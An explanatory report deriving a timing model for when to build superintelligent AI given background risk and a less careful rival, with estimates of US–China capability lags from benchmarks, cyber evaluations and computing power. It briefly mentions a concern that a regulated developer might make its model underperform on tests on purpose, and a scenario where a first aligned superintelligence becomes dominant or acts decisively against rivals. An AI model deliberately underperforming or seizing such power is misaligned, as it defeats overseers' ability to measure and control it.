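# The risk that a less careful developer builds a dangerous technology first during a delay, and how to estimate it

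## The cost of waiting in the basic timing model

Some technologies could cause a catastrophe when first used but, if that goes well, could prevent other catastrophes later. Most writers on the subject have in mind superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. A biological technique that ends pandemics but could start one, or a climate intervention that could go wrong on a planetary scale, raises the same problem. Anyone who can build such a technology has to decide when to do it. Waiting gives safety researchers more time, so the eventual launch is less dangerous. But it also keeps everyone exposed to the hazards the technology would have removed and gives a less careful developer the chance to launch first.

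The choice became a practical one for AI companies in 2026. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, argued that slowing down could allow a year or two for safety work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out four ways of pacing the leading laboratories. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares them. Judging any such proposal requires some account of the downsides of delay, which timing models are meant to provide. In these models, the *decider* is the company, country or group of countries deciding whether to delay. The *crossing* is the act of building the technology and putting it into use. A *rival* is any developer outside the decider's control who could cross first.

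### State risk, step risk and hazard rates

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk by how they depend on time. A *state risk* comes from being in some condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are state risks for humanity, and so is nuclear war for as long as armed states have no authority above them. A *step risk* comes from making a transition, and it ends once the transition is complete. A step risk is not necessarily proportional to the time the transition takes, just as running through a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger.

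If the crossing is a step risk and preparation can reduce it, there is a case for delay. In 2014, Bostrom thought this case was fairly good. He judged that freezing technology at its 2014 level for a decade would add very little existential state risk (risk to humanity's survival or its whole future), while ten more years of preparation might reduce the step risk considerably. He added the condition that the freeze must come when state risk is low.

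That condition matters more now, because AI systems already in use can be dangerous. Gan therefore assumes that AI development carries both kinds of risk. Operating a model of a given capability adds danger every month, and advancing to a stronger model adds danger for each unit of capability gained, however fast the advance. A pause stops the danger from advancing, but the danger from operating existing models continues.

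Modellers add up danger over time using a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard of catastrophe is 0.01 a month, close to the cap per company that the AI Futures Project offered as an example. Over a year the hazards sum to 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is slightly below 12% because the hazard in later months only matters if no catastrophe has happened earlier. The difference is negligible for hazards of a fraction of a percent a year.

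The relevant hazard during a delay is the *background hazard*, b, which is the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes other than a crossing by the decider or a rival.

### Binder's model

Binder's 2021 model is the simplest one built from these parts. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises it as a minimalist trade-off between accumulated background risk and the one-off risk of the transition. Binder assumes that the decider can build a superintelligent system at any moment, and that a safe system would secure humanity permanently while an unsafe one would cause its extinction. The decider wants only to maximise the chance of the good outcome.

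Start with survival. In each short stretch of time the background hazard removes a fraction b of whatever chance of survival remains, so the chance that humanity is still there at time t is

S(t) = e^(−bt).

Now let r(t) be the decider's *own risk*, the chance that a crossing at time t ends in catastrophe. The crossing succeeds with probability 1 − r(t), and humanity has to reach it first, so the overall chance of a good outcome is

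P(t) = e^(−bt) × (1 − r(t)).

Waiting a little longer is worthwhile if P is still rising. Its rate of change is

P′(t) = e^(−bt) × [−r′(t) − b(1 − r(t))],

where r′(t) is negative as long as safety is improving. This is positive when

−r′(t) / (1 − r(t)) > b.

The left side is the proportional gain in safety, meaning the yearly percentage growth in the chance that a crossing goes well. The decider should keep waiting while this gain exceeds the background hazard, and go ahead when the two are equal.

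Binder's own example has own risk falling by 10% of its current value each year, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year. A steady proportional decline means r(t) = r₀e^(−kt), where r₀ is the starting risk and k is about 0.105 (the continuous equivalent of 10% a year). Then −r′ equals kr, and setting kr/(1 − r) equal to b gives the risk at which to stop waiting:

r* = b / (b + k) = 0.001 / 0.106, or about 1%.

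When a careful developer's own risk is 1%, another year of safety work lowers it by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, while another year of waiting adds about the same amount of risk that a less careful developer builds the technology first and causes harm.

The starting risk affects how long the wait is, but not r*. A decider who begins at 20% would wait 29 years, during which the background hazard would accumulate to about 3%. Waiting would give a 96% chance of a good outcome, compared with 80% for crossing at once. The 29-year figure assumes that safety research keeps reducing the risk by the same proportion each year for three decades, so it is not a forecast.

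The best length of delay also depends on how AI risk declines over time. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, uses a rougher version of the same rule, delaying as long as another year reduces AI risk more than it increases other risks. McAleese guesses, with much stated uncertainty, that AI risk starts at 50% and falls by one percentage point a year. Under Binder's rule, the proportional gain in safety is then 2% a year at first and never drops below 1%. With b at 0.1%, the decider should wait the full 50 years, until no risk remains. The answer is different if the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year, because the yearly gains then shrink along with the risk.

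In the model, if the background hazard b never falls to zero, the decider should eventually go ahead, however dangerous the technology remains, because waiting forever makes catastrophe certain. The value of b also depends on whose survival counts. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war faces a larger hazard than humanity as a whole does. If that hazard is 1% a year and safety improves as before, the government would go ahead once the technology's own risk fell to about 9%. Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could increase total danger if it lowers the risk to a level that such a government accepts but humanity should not.

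Background hazard need not stay constant either. Gan describes a scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, in which an 18-month burst of AI progress carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A month's pause at the start removes about 0.119 from the total hazard ahead and adds only about 0.002 in exposure. From roughly month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the systems already running are dangerous and there is little hazard left ahead that new safety knowledge could reduce.

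### Ordinary mortality as the hazard

Bostrom's 2026 paper uses a much larger value for b. He adopts a *person-affecting* stance, which here means counting only the interests of people already alive. For them, the main danger of waiting is ordinary death from age and disease. He compares their situation to that of a patient with serious heart disease who is considering an operation. The daily risk of doing nothing is small but adds up, the operation might kill the patient at once, and a better surgeon might become available later.

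He sets average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, which corresponds to a death rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, a year. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine holds everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 1/1,400 a year. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97%.

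Once delay can buy safety, the decider picks the date that maximises expected remaining years of life. Writing m₀ and m₁ for the death rates before and after launch, the risk at which to go ahead is

r* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

With own risk again falling 10% a year, this comes to about 19%. The formula is Binder's with 2.5% in place of 0.1%, apart from the small correction for deaths after launch. A decider starting at 20% risk would now wait eight months instead of 29 years. Almost all of that difference comes from the choice of whose deaths count as a cost of waiting, so the 19% figure is only as sound as that choice. Many living people also want humanity to outlast them, which a count of life-years leaves out. Bostrom leaves the *impersonal* analysis, which includes possible future generations, to later work.

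Discounting future years at 3% lengthens the best delay in his basic model, and so does assuming that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. A better quality of life after launch shortens the delay. The best delay is longest when the starting risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow. It is shorter when progress is fast, because the safety work is soon done, and when progress is negligible, because waiting then barely reduces the risk.

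A more elaborate version splits the wait into the time until a superintelligent system is ready and a deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly, and to slow down over the following years. Under those assumptions, a pause of months or a few years is often best, and it can make sense to hurry through the earlier period to reach the pause sooner. He also lets the death rate change when the system becomes available. Another variant adds safety tests, and the decider launches sooner after passes and later after failures.

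### Where the rival appears

In all of these models, a single decision-maker controls the date. After the formal analysis, Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has full control over the timing of superintelligence, and he lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong.

Many of the fourteen concerns about a pause do not involve rivals. A pause might come too early and discredit a later, more useful one. It might create paperwork without improving safety, prolong exposure to the dangers of existing AI, or become a permanent ban. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance abruptly when it ends. Enforcement might require an oppressive state.

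Other items concern rivals. Work might continue in secret, or shift to less scrupulous actors or less cooperative states. Parties to an international agreement might cheat by running covert programmes. Calls for a pause might draw attention to the technology's strategic importance and intensify the competition.

Bostrom then compares pauses by who starts them. He finds it relatively attractive for a front-runner to use its own lead to work on safety, partly because such a pause ends once a competitor catches up. Government moratoria can last longer and cause more of the listed failures. An international ban without tight enforcement could leave development to the states least willing to cooperate. These warnings are sensible, but the equations include none of them, so they do not affect the 19% or the recommended length of any pause.

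This gap remains in more recent work. Gan's model represents the rival only as a deadline, set at twelve months of delay in the main scenario. An eleven-month delay therefore carries no penalty for the risk from the rival, while a thirteen-month delay is not allowed. A separate literature models rivals as players in a race, including *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which compares competing developers with a single planner acting for society.

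Neither Binder's formula nor any of Bostrom's has a separate term for a rival who crosses first. Binder does mention malicious AI systems among the threats that a safe superintelligence could guard against, but b is a poor fit for a rival's crossing because it counts every event it covers as the loss of everything. A rival's crossing might go well, and it would pre-empt the decider's own crossing, which might have gone badly.

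## Adding a less careful rival to the timing model

If a rival crosses during a delay, the rival's chance of catastrophe replaces the decider's. The model therefore needs two more quantities. The *arrival rate*, λ, is the yearly chance that a rival crosses while the decider waits, given that no rival has crossed yet. The *rival's risk*, q, is the chance that the rival's crossing ends in catastrophe. Subtracting the decider's risk, r, gives the *excess risk*, q − r, which is how much more likely catastrophe is if the rival crosses instead of the decider.

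The formula derived here is this report's own extension of Binder's model, but one part of it is much older. In *Risky R & D with Rivalry*, Kamien and Schwartz (1974) studied a firm deciding how fast to spend on an invention that a competitor might complete first. They described the competitor by its hazard rate of finishing first. In their equations, this rate adds to the discount rate, at which the firm marks down future income. This works because a firm that loses the race gets nothing in their model, whereas humanity can still do well after a rival's crossing.

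### Deriving the condition

Suppose the decider plans to cross at time T. Until then, either a background catastrophe or a rival's crossing can end the wait. If the two are independent, their rates add, and the chance that neither has happened by time t is e^(−(b+λ)t).

A good outcome can now come about in two ways: a rival crosses before T and succeeds, or the decider reaches T and succeeds. Adding the two chances gives

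P(T) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(1 − q) e^(−(b+λ)t) dt + e^(−(b+λ)T) × (1 − r(T)).

The integral runs over every moment before T. At each one it multiplies the chance that the wait is still going on, the rate at which a rival crosses, and the chance that the rival's crossing goes well. The second part is Binder's expression with λ added to b. The rate of change with respect to T is

P′(T) = e^(−(b+λ)T) × [λ(1 − q) − (b + λ)(1 − r) − r′].

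The exponential factor is always positive, so only the bracket matters. Inside it, λ(1 − q) − λ(1 − r) simplifies to −λ(q − r). Waiting therefore pays while

**−r′ > b(1 − r) + λ(q − r).**

The left side is the yearly fall in the decider's own risk, in percentage points. The first term on the right is the risk added by background hazard, which is the yearly chance of a background catastrophe times the chance of success that it would destroy. The second is the risk added by the rival, which is the yearly chance that a rival crosses times the extra danger if the rival crosses instead of the decider. When λ is zero, the condition is the same as Binder's.

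In one example, the background hazard is 0.05% a year, the rival's risk is 20%, the rival's arrival rate is 10% a year, and the decider's own risk falls at a rate of 20% a year. When own risk is 10%, waiting reduces it by 2 percentage points a year. Waiting also adds 0.045 points a year of risk from the background hazard and 1 point from the rival, so the decider should keep waiting. When own risk has fallen to 5%, waiting reduces it by only 1 point a year. The rival now adds 1.5 points a year, because losing the chance to go first matters more when the decider is much safer than the rival. The best time to cross is therefore when own risk is between 10% and 5%.

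### The stopping point in numbers

If own risk falls at a steady proportional rate k, as in Binder's example, the own risk at which to stop waiting becomes

r* = (b + λq) / (k + b + λ).

The table uses the same values as before, with k = 0.2. Because k is a continuous rate, the decider's own risk falls by about 18% of its value over a full year. The waits and outcomes assume that the decider starts at 20%, the same as the rival.

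| Arrival rate λ | Own risk at which to stop waiting | Length of wait | Chance that a rival crosses first | Chance of a good outcome | Stopping point if every rival crossing counted as a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 0.25% | 22 years | 0% | 98.7% | 0.25% |
| 10% a year | 6.8% | 5.4 years | 42% | 87.5% | 33% |
| 30% a year | 12.1% | 2.5 years | 53% | 83.6% | 60% |

Crossing at once would give an 80% chance of a good outcome in every row. Even at the 30% arrival rate, where the rival is more likely than not to cross first, waiting two and a half years is better than crossing at once. The decider starts out no safer than the rival, so it initially loses nothing if the rival crosses first, and the loss grows only as the decider's safety work succeeds.

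The formula for r* is a weighted average of the stopping point without a rival, 0.25%, and the rival's risk, 20%. The weight on the rival's risk is λ/(k + b + λ), which is about a third when λ is 10% and about 60% when λ is 30%. As λ grows, the stopping point approaches 20% but never passes it. A decider should therefore not accept more danger than the rival would create merely to keep the rival from going first. The one exception is when the background hazard is high enough to justify crossing at that level of risk even without a rival.

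Adding a rival also changes older arguments for very long delays. McAleese compared a one-point yearly fall in AI risk with a yearly state risk of about 0.003% from natural hazards, nuclear war and environmental damage, a ratio of roughly 300 to 1. He concluded that, on state risk alone, humanity could delay for a thousand years, but he put the danger from other new technologies much higher and did not recommend such a delay. If a rival's risk stays at McAleese's starting value of 50% and its arrival rate, λ, is 10% a year, then after ten years of waiting the decider's own risk has fallen to 40% and the rival's excess risk is 10 points. Waiting then adds 1 point of expected risk a year from the rival, which cancels the gain from safety work. The decider should go ahead at that point, with 40% risk remaining. When safety improves by a fixed number of points a year and both developers start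 with the same risk, the best wait is close to 1/λ, whatever the speed of improvement.

### Why only the excess risk counts

Only the extra risk from a rival's crossing, q − r, counts against waiting, but people who argue against a delay often speak as if the whole danger did. The last column of the table follows their reasoning by replacing q − r with 1 − r, which treats every rival crossing as the loss of everything. With an arrival rate of 10%, the decider would then go ahead at a risk of 33% to forestall a rival whose risk is 20%. If the decider's own risk is 10%, this mistake raises the rival term from 1 point a year to 9.

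The same column describes a decision-maker who cares only about being first. A company that earns nothing if a competitor wins is like Kamien and Schwartz's firm, and its best stopping point is 33% or 60%, even though it also gains nothing from a catastrophe. At an arrival rate of 10%, the company's stopping point is about five times the one that maximises the chance of a good outcome for everyone. So a developer may be right that waiting would hurt its business, even when waiting would improve the chance of a good outcome for everyone.

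The rival term is negative when the decider is the less careful developer. If the decider's own risk is 30% and the rival's is 20%, an arrival rate of 10% a year adds a point a year to the benefit of waiting, because the safer developer might build the technology first. With several rivals, the total is the sum of each one's arrival rate times its excess risk, so an equally careful rival adds nothing, however close behind it is.

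### What the formula assumes

The condition depends on four assumptions, and some of them matter much more than others.

In the extended formula, the first crossing settles the matter, and a rival's crossing has the same two final outcomes that Binder gives the decider's. Bostrom notes that there may be no single moment of launch, only a series of advances and deployments, though he expects the main considerations to carry over. They carry over only partly to the rival term. If the technology arrives in stages, a rival that reaches an early stage first has not settled the outcome, because the leader can still resume its own work or build defences against the rival's system. λ should then measure how soon a rival could reach the stage that decides the outcome. An estimate based on how soon a rival could match the leader's current model will be too high.

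The most important assumption is that a careful first crossing protects against later careless ones, since this is the only reason to want the decider to go first. McAleese makes this assumption explicitly, arguing that the first aligned superintelligence (one that pursues the goals its makers intended) could become the dominant power in the world or take some decisive action that prevents dangerous successors, so a later unaligned system would probably do little harm. But a company that builds a safe system has no obvious authority to stop its competitors from building unsafe ones.

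Suppose the decider's own risk is 5%, the rival's is 20%, and the rival will eventually build the technology whatever the decider does. If going first gives full protection against the rival's system, the chance of a good outcome is 95%, compared with 80% if the rival goes first, a gain of 15 percentage points. If going first removes only half the danger from the rival's system, the chance is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, and the gain falls to 5.5 points. If going first gives no protection, the world must survive both systems, and the chance is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. That is worse than letting the rival go first, provided the decider then holds back until its own system is safe. Without protection, most or all of the rival term therefore disappears. Anyone who cites a rival as a reason to hurry should explain how building the safer system first would prevent harm from the rival's.

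The model assumes a constant arrival rate, which implies that a rival who has worked for ten years is no closer to finishing than one who started yesterday. Economists have often accepted this assumption for convenience. Fethke and Birch (1982), in *Rivalry and the Timing of Innovation*, observed that the literature on product innovation usually made it, and they built an alternative for races with many competitors. Kamien and Schwartz let the rate rise over time but not fall. The waiting condition still works when λ changes, using the current value at each moment, but the formula for r* and the waits in the table do not. If λ is close to zero at first and climbs as the rival catches up, the early part of a delay adds almost no risk from the rival, and the later part adds more than the average rate suggests. If λ is about to fall, perhaps because governments are close to an agreement, the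 condition can fail this year and hold next year, so a decider who acts on this year's result alone may go ahead too soon.

The model holds the rival's risk, q, fixed, so the gap between the rival's risk and the decider's widens as the decider's safety improves, and the rival term grows during the wait. If the rival adopts the decider's safety methods, q also falls, which keeps the gap smaller and makes the best wait longer. If the rival takes less care as it gets closer, q rises and the best wait is shorter.

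### How λ depends on who decides

The arrival rate λ covers only developers outside the decider's control, so it depends on who is deciding. For a single company, it includes every other company, at home and abroad, and government programmes. For a country that can bind all of its own developers, it includes only foreign developers. Under a worldwide agreement, it includes only developers who break the agreement.

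Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a simple way to estimate how soon others would obtain the equivalent of a powerful model that one laboratory already has. They might develop it themselves, steal it, buy access through intermediaries, use a competitor's release, or train their own model on the original's outputs (distillation). If each route has a constant rate and the routes are independent, the overall rate is the sum of their rates, and the expected time until the first one succeeds is one divided by that sum. The model excludes common shocks, such as a single leaked method that advances every rival at once. If such shocks are possible, combining separate estimates for each rival would give a misleading total.

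As an illustration, suppose that other domestic companies have a combined arrival rate of 40% a year, foreign programmes 10%, and secret violators of a worldwide agreement 2%. Each rival carries a risk of 20%, and the other values come from the table. A company acting alone faces a λ of 50% and should stop waiting when its own risk falls to 14%. A country faces 10% and should stop at 6.8%, while the parties to the agreement face 2% and should stop at 2%. Starting from a risk of 20%, they would wait about 1.7, 5.4 and 11 years respectively. The technology and the pace of safety work are the same in all three cases, so the waits differ only because λ does. A company that cites its competitors as a reason not to pause alone has therefore given no reason to oppose a rule that also binds them.

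The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) describes rules that would bind every leading American company, so the remaining rival is China. It suggests setting the permitted level of risk at what the United States could achieve alone, assuming other countries do not regulate adequately. The United States could then respond in kind if China adopted similar rules, and relax the limit if China sped up, so the stopping point moves with λ. The proposal also holds that American restraint would slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. If so, the rival's arrival rate depends partly on the leader's pace, and an estimate made while the leader is moving at full speed will be too high once the leader slows down.

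Even a worldwide agreement does not bring λ to zero. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause while each can still advance in secret. As computing power grows during the pause, a secret programme needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, so the other side has less time to detect it and respond. Even if λ starts low because everyone has signed, it may therefore rise the longer the agreement lasts. Gan finds that the two countries can sustain cooperation if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either gains from cooperating.

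### The rival as a deadline

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan instead represents the rival only by a 12-month deadline. In the model, a regulator promises to keep two limits. The *risk ceiling* limits the monthly hazard of catastrophe from the leading developers' AI, and the *development deadline* limits how many months late any capability milestone may arrive. The 12-month figure comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader who had stopped. The deadline applies to every milestone because a rival could overtake the leader at any of them.

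Gan's numerical scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. The scenario permits 12 months of delay, so development may last up to 30 months. Without any safety research, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. If developers put all their computing power into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so meeting the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. That fits within 30 months, but developers also have to build the technology in that time. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan could meet both the ceiling and the 30-month limit.

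One plan starts with 12 months of safety research and no advance in capability. Developers then follow the original 18-month path a year late. Available computing power quadruples in that year, so repeating the path uses an eighth of the total instead of half, and the remaining seven eighths can go to safety research. The plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received before month 30.

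Gan says these figures follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments and are not estimates. The 75% is high. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10%. Scaling the danger and the ceiling down together leaves the required productivity unchanged. The 8% covers only the leading developers' own AI, and the danger of a rival crossing during the 30 months would add to it.

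The best length for a pause also depends on whether the model uses a deadline or a hazard. For pauses after which development repeats its original path, Gan proves that the length with the lowest risk is always either zero or the full permitted delay. If the first month of a pause is worthwhile, so is every later month up to the limit, because an extra month doesn't increase exposure to the rival. With a hazard, every month of delay adds to the risk that the rival builds the technology first, and the best length is usually somewhere between zero and the limit.

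The deadline also leaves out q. It stays at 12 months whether the rival is far more reckless than the leader or nearly as careful. In the extended formula, a rival with no excess risk gives no reason to hurry, however close it is. The results also depend heavily on the exact date. With the ceiling unchanged, shortening the permitted delay from 12 months to 6 would raise the minimum productivity from 57% to 72% of the assumed value.

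We can instead add a rival to Gan's scenario as a hazard. A one-month pause at the start lowers the total hazard ahead by a net 0.117. Suppose the rival's crossing would be certain to end in catastrophe, which is the worst case for waiting. The pause then adds one month's worth of the rival's arrival rate to the hazard, so it still lowers the total unless that rate is above 0.117 a month, or about 1.4 a year. A rival with that rate would arrive after eight or nine months on average. An early pause in this scenario therefore lowers the hazard unless the rival is very close, mainly because full-speed development is so dangerous in the scenario and safety research is so productive.

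A deadline is the better description when the rival's schedule is fairly well known and being overtaken would be unacceptable whatever the rival's risk. It suits a single visible competitor that needs a known minimum time to build data centres and train a model. It also suits a regulator who must write a rule in advance and wants a guarantee that does not depend on anyone's estimate of q. Gan lists the fixed deadline among the model's limitations, since in practice a race would determine the limit on delay.

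A hazard rate describes a rival better than a deadline does when the date is uncertain, when there are several rivals, or when the danger comes from theft or a secret programme that could succeed at any time. It also puts the rival in the same units as the background hazard and the gains from safety work, so all three can be compared. A deadline is the extreme case in which the hazard rate is zero until a certain date and very high afterwards. Most real rivals fall between a deadline and a constant rate, with little chance of building the technology in the first months of a delay and a rising chance after that.

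## Measuring how far behind rivals are

The chance that a rival builds the technology during a delay depends heavily on how far behind it was at the start. A rival that needs several years to catch up adds little risk to a six-month pause, while one that needs a few weeks may finish before the pause has achieved anything. In AI, analysts usually measure this gap as a *lag*, the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. A *catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped. The two can differ a lot because much of a follower's progress may come from *diffusion*, the spread of capability from the leader to others through publication, copying, theft, staff moves or released models. A follower that has been learning from the leader may slow down once there is nothing new to learn.

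Estimates of the American lead over China run from a few weeks to a few years. Some analysts rely on test scores, some count computing power, and others give their own overall judgement.

### Lags in test scores

The usual method is to take a follower's score on a benchmark (a standard test of AI systems) and look up when the leader first reached it. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. In data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

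Epoch AI has a newer estimate for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models. The leading open-weight models in those months were Chinese, so the estimate is also a rough update on how far behind China is. Epoch AI had estimated the open-weight lag at three months in October 2025, so its figures do not show the gap steadily narrowing.

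American laboratories are closer to one another. In late April 2026, OpenAI's best public model scored about 159 in Epoch AI's data, Google's about 157, Anthropic's about 156 and Meta's about 155. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch. At that rate, Google and Anthropic were less than three months behind OpenAI, and Meta less than four. A company that pauses alone should look at these lags, because its nearest rival is probably another American company.

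All of these numbers depend on how the analyst turns scores into months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 notes that models come out at intervals and rarely have identical scores, so a follower's lag depends on whether it is compared with the next model above it or the next one below. Scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each side's scores and measure the distance between the lines.

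Epoch's data on Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, show how much this matters. It scored 151.6.

| Comparison | US model | Lag of Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Time since a slightly stronger model | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025) | 5 months |
| Time since a slightly weaker model | GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) | 8.4 months |
| Score gap on release day, at 14 points a year | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7, March 2026) | 5.3 months |
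| Score gap three days later, at 14 points a year | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4, April 2026) | 6.6 months |

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range equal to about nine months of progress at the usual speed. Part of that uncertainty probably applies to all models and cancels out in a comparison, but a difference of one or two months between published lags still means very little.

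Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. Such small percentages don't establish near parity, because a percentage of a score depends on where the scale starts. On Epoch's index, the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models was about 5% of the leading score, but it corresponded to four months by Epoch's direct measurement, or seven at the average rate of progress.

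### The lag in dangerous capabilities

A general score may be a poor measure of the capabilities that make a crossing dangerous. The most detailed public measurements of one such capability, cyberattack, are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open models were catching up on these tests.

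The study came just after two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made what UK AISI says are some of the largest advances it has seen since it began testing in 2023. UK AISI warns that the study's result does not predict whether open models will match them.

Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3, on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together and reported early results in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the most capable models did so 20 times on average. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American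 models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

The two institutes did not convert this gap into months, but their results put an upper limit on it for one exercise. GLM-5.2 had matched a model from November 2025 on the simulated network, and Kimi K3 went further, so Kimi K3's lag on that exercise was less than eight months. The assessment was preliminary and covered only a few cyber tests.

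On general tests, the same model looked much closer to the frontier. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier, in the rankings of the testing company Artificial Analysis. It trailed only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up, while the conventional view was that it lagged by six to eight months.

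The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weak cyber results. This is plausible because American developers restrict what their public models will do in cyberattacks, so followers have less to copy. If so, general benchmarks make followers look closest in the skills that leaders display openly and understate their lag in the skills that leaders withhold. An estimate of λ should then give more weight to tests of the capabilities needed for the crossing.

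### Tuning to tests and unreleased models

Developers know which public benchmarks their customers look at and can train for them. A follower that does this more than the leader will appear closer than it is. The AI Futures Project recommends that governments include private tests when they measure capability, because companies cannot prepare for questions they have not seen. It also worries that a regulated company might deliberately make its model underperform. Testers can also underestimate a model by accident. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models it tested, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

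Unreleased models distort the comparison in the other direction. Benchmark lags are mostly measured between release dates, but a laboratory may use its best model internally for months before releasing it. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a 2026 forum comment, gives an example. Kimi K2.6 slightly outscored Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on one index about two months after Opus came out, which suggests a lag of under two months. But the commenter says that Anthropic already had the stronger Mythos internally in February, while Moonshot probably released Kimi within a couple of weeks of finishing it. Allowing for both, the commenter puts the true gap at about six months.

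The timing model should usually use the lag between the best internal models, since a laboratory could build the dangerous technology without releasing anything to the public. Outsiders rarely know that lag, or whether a Chinese laboratory or a government programme is keeping a more capable model secret, which would make the true lag shorter than it appears.

Public scores give some evidence on whether followers are gaining. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) used ratings from LM Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. For 12 developers with enough releases, they compared the developer's gap behind its best rival in a category, such as coding or mathematics, with its improvement at the next release. Being ten points further behind went with 4.8 points more improvement on average, a coefficient of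 0.48. The reported standard error implies a range of roughly 0.25 to 0.7 for that coefficient, and the relationship was positive for ten of the 12 developers.

The calculation removes each developer's typical progress in a category and the gains common to all developers in that quarter. The result shows that developers improve more than usual where they are further behind than usual, while the leader keeps improving. It therefore doesn't mean that a follower closes half the gap with every release. The relationship was strongest among weaker models, so it may overstate how quickly the closest rival is gaining. Random errors in the ratings could produce a similar pattern, since an unusually low score tends to be followed by a higher one, but Raman and colleagues found that such noise alone did not explain it.

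They also measured the gaps directly. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the distance from the top model to the tenth-ranked one fell by 53%, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4 times. For a single company that pauses, having more close rivals matters even if the nearest is no closer than before, because each additional developer near the front adds to λ. However, the ratings are based on votes, and people may struggle to tell two very good answers apart, so the ratings could converge while the models' ability to do difficult research does not.

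### Computing power

Some analysts think capability lag is the wrong thing to measure. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, October 2026), Parrack argues that America's few months' lead in research is fragile because China could quickly erase much of it by stealing model weights, copying algorithms or distilling American models. Computing power is harder to copy, and Parrack puts America's advantage in it at about 9 to 1.

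Other estimates are similar. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77% of total AI computing capacity and China 12%, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the ratio at 10 to 1 and growing.

The difference in national computing power overstates the difference in research speed. Several American companies share the country's chips, so Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. Research speed also grows less than proportionally with computing power, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack suggests that a 3.5-fold advantage might mean research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally good AI. This is close to assuming that research speed grows with the square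 root of computing power, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87.

On these numbers, an American laboratory could match a Chinese one's research speed with about 29% of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security or serving customers. If it used twice as much computing power for research as its Chinese counterpart, it would have 43% left for other work and, under the square-root rule, would move about 1.4 times as fast. Parrack therefore thinks the United States could slow down, giving up some of its lead and then rebuilding it.

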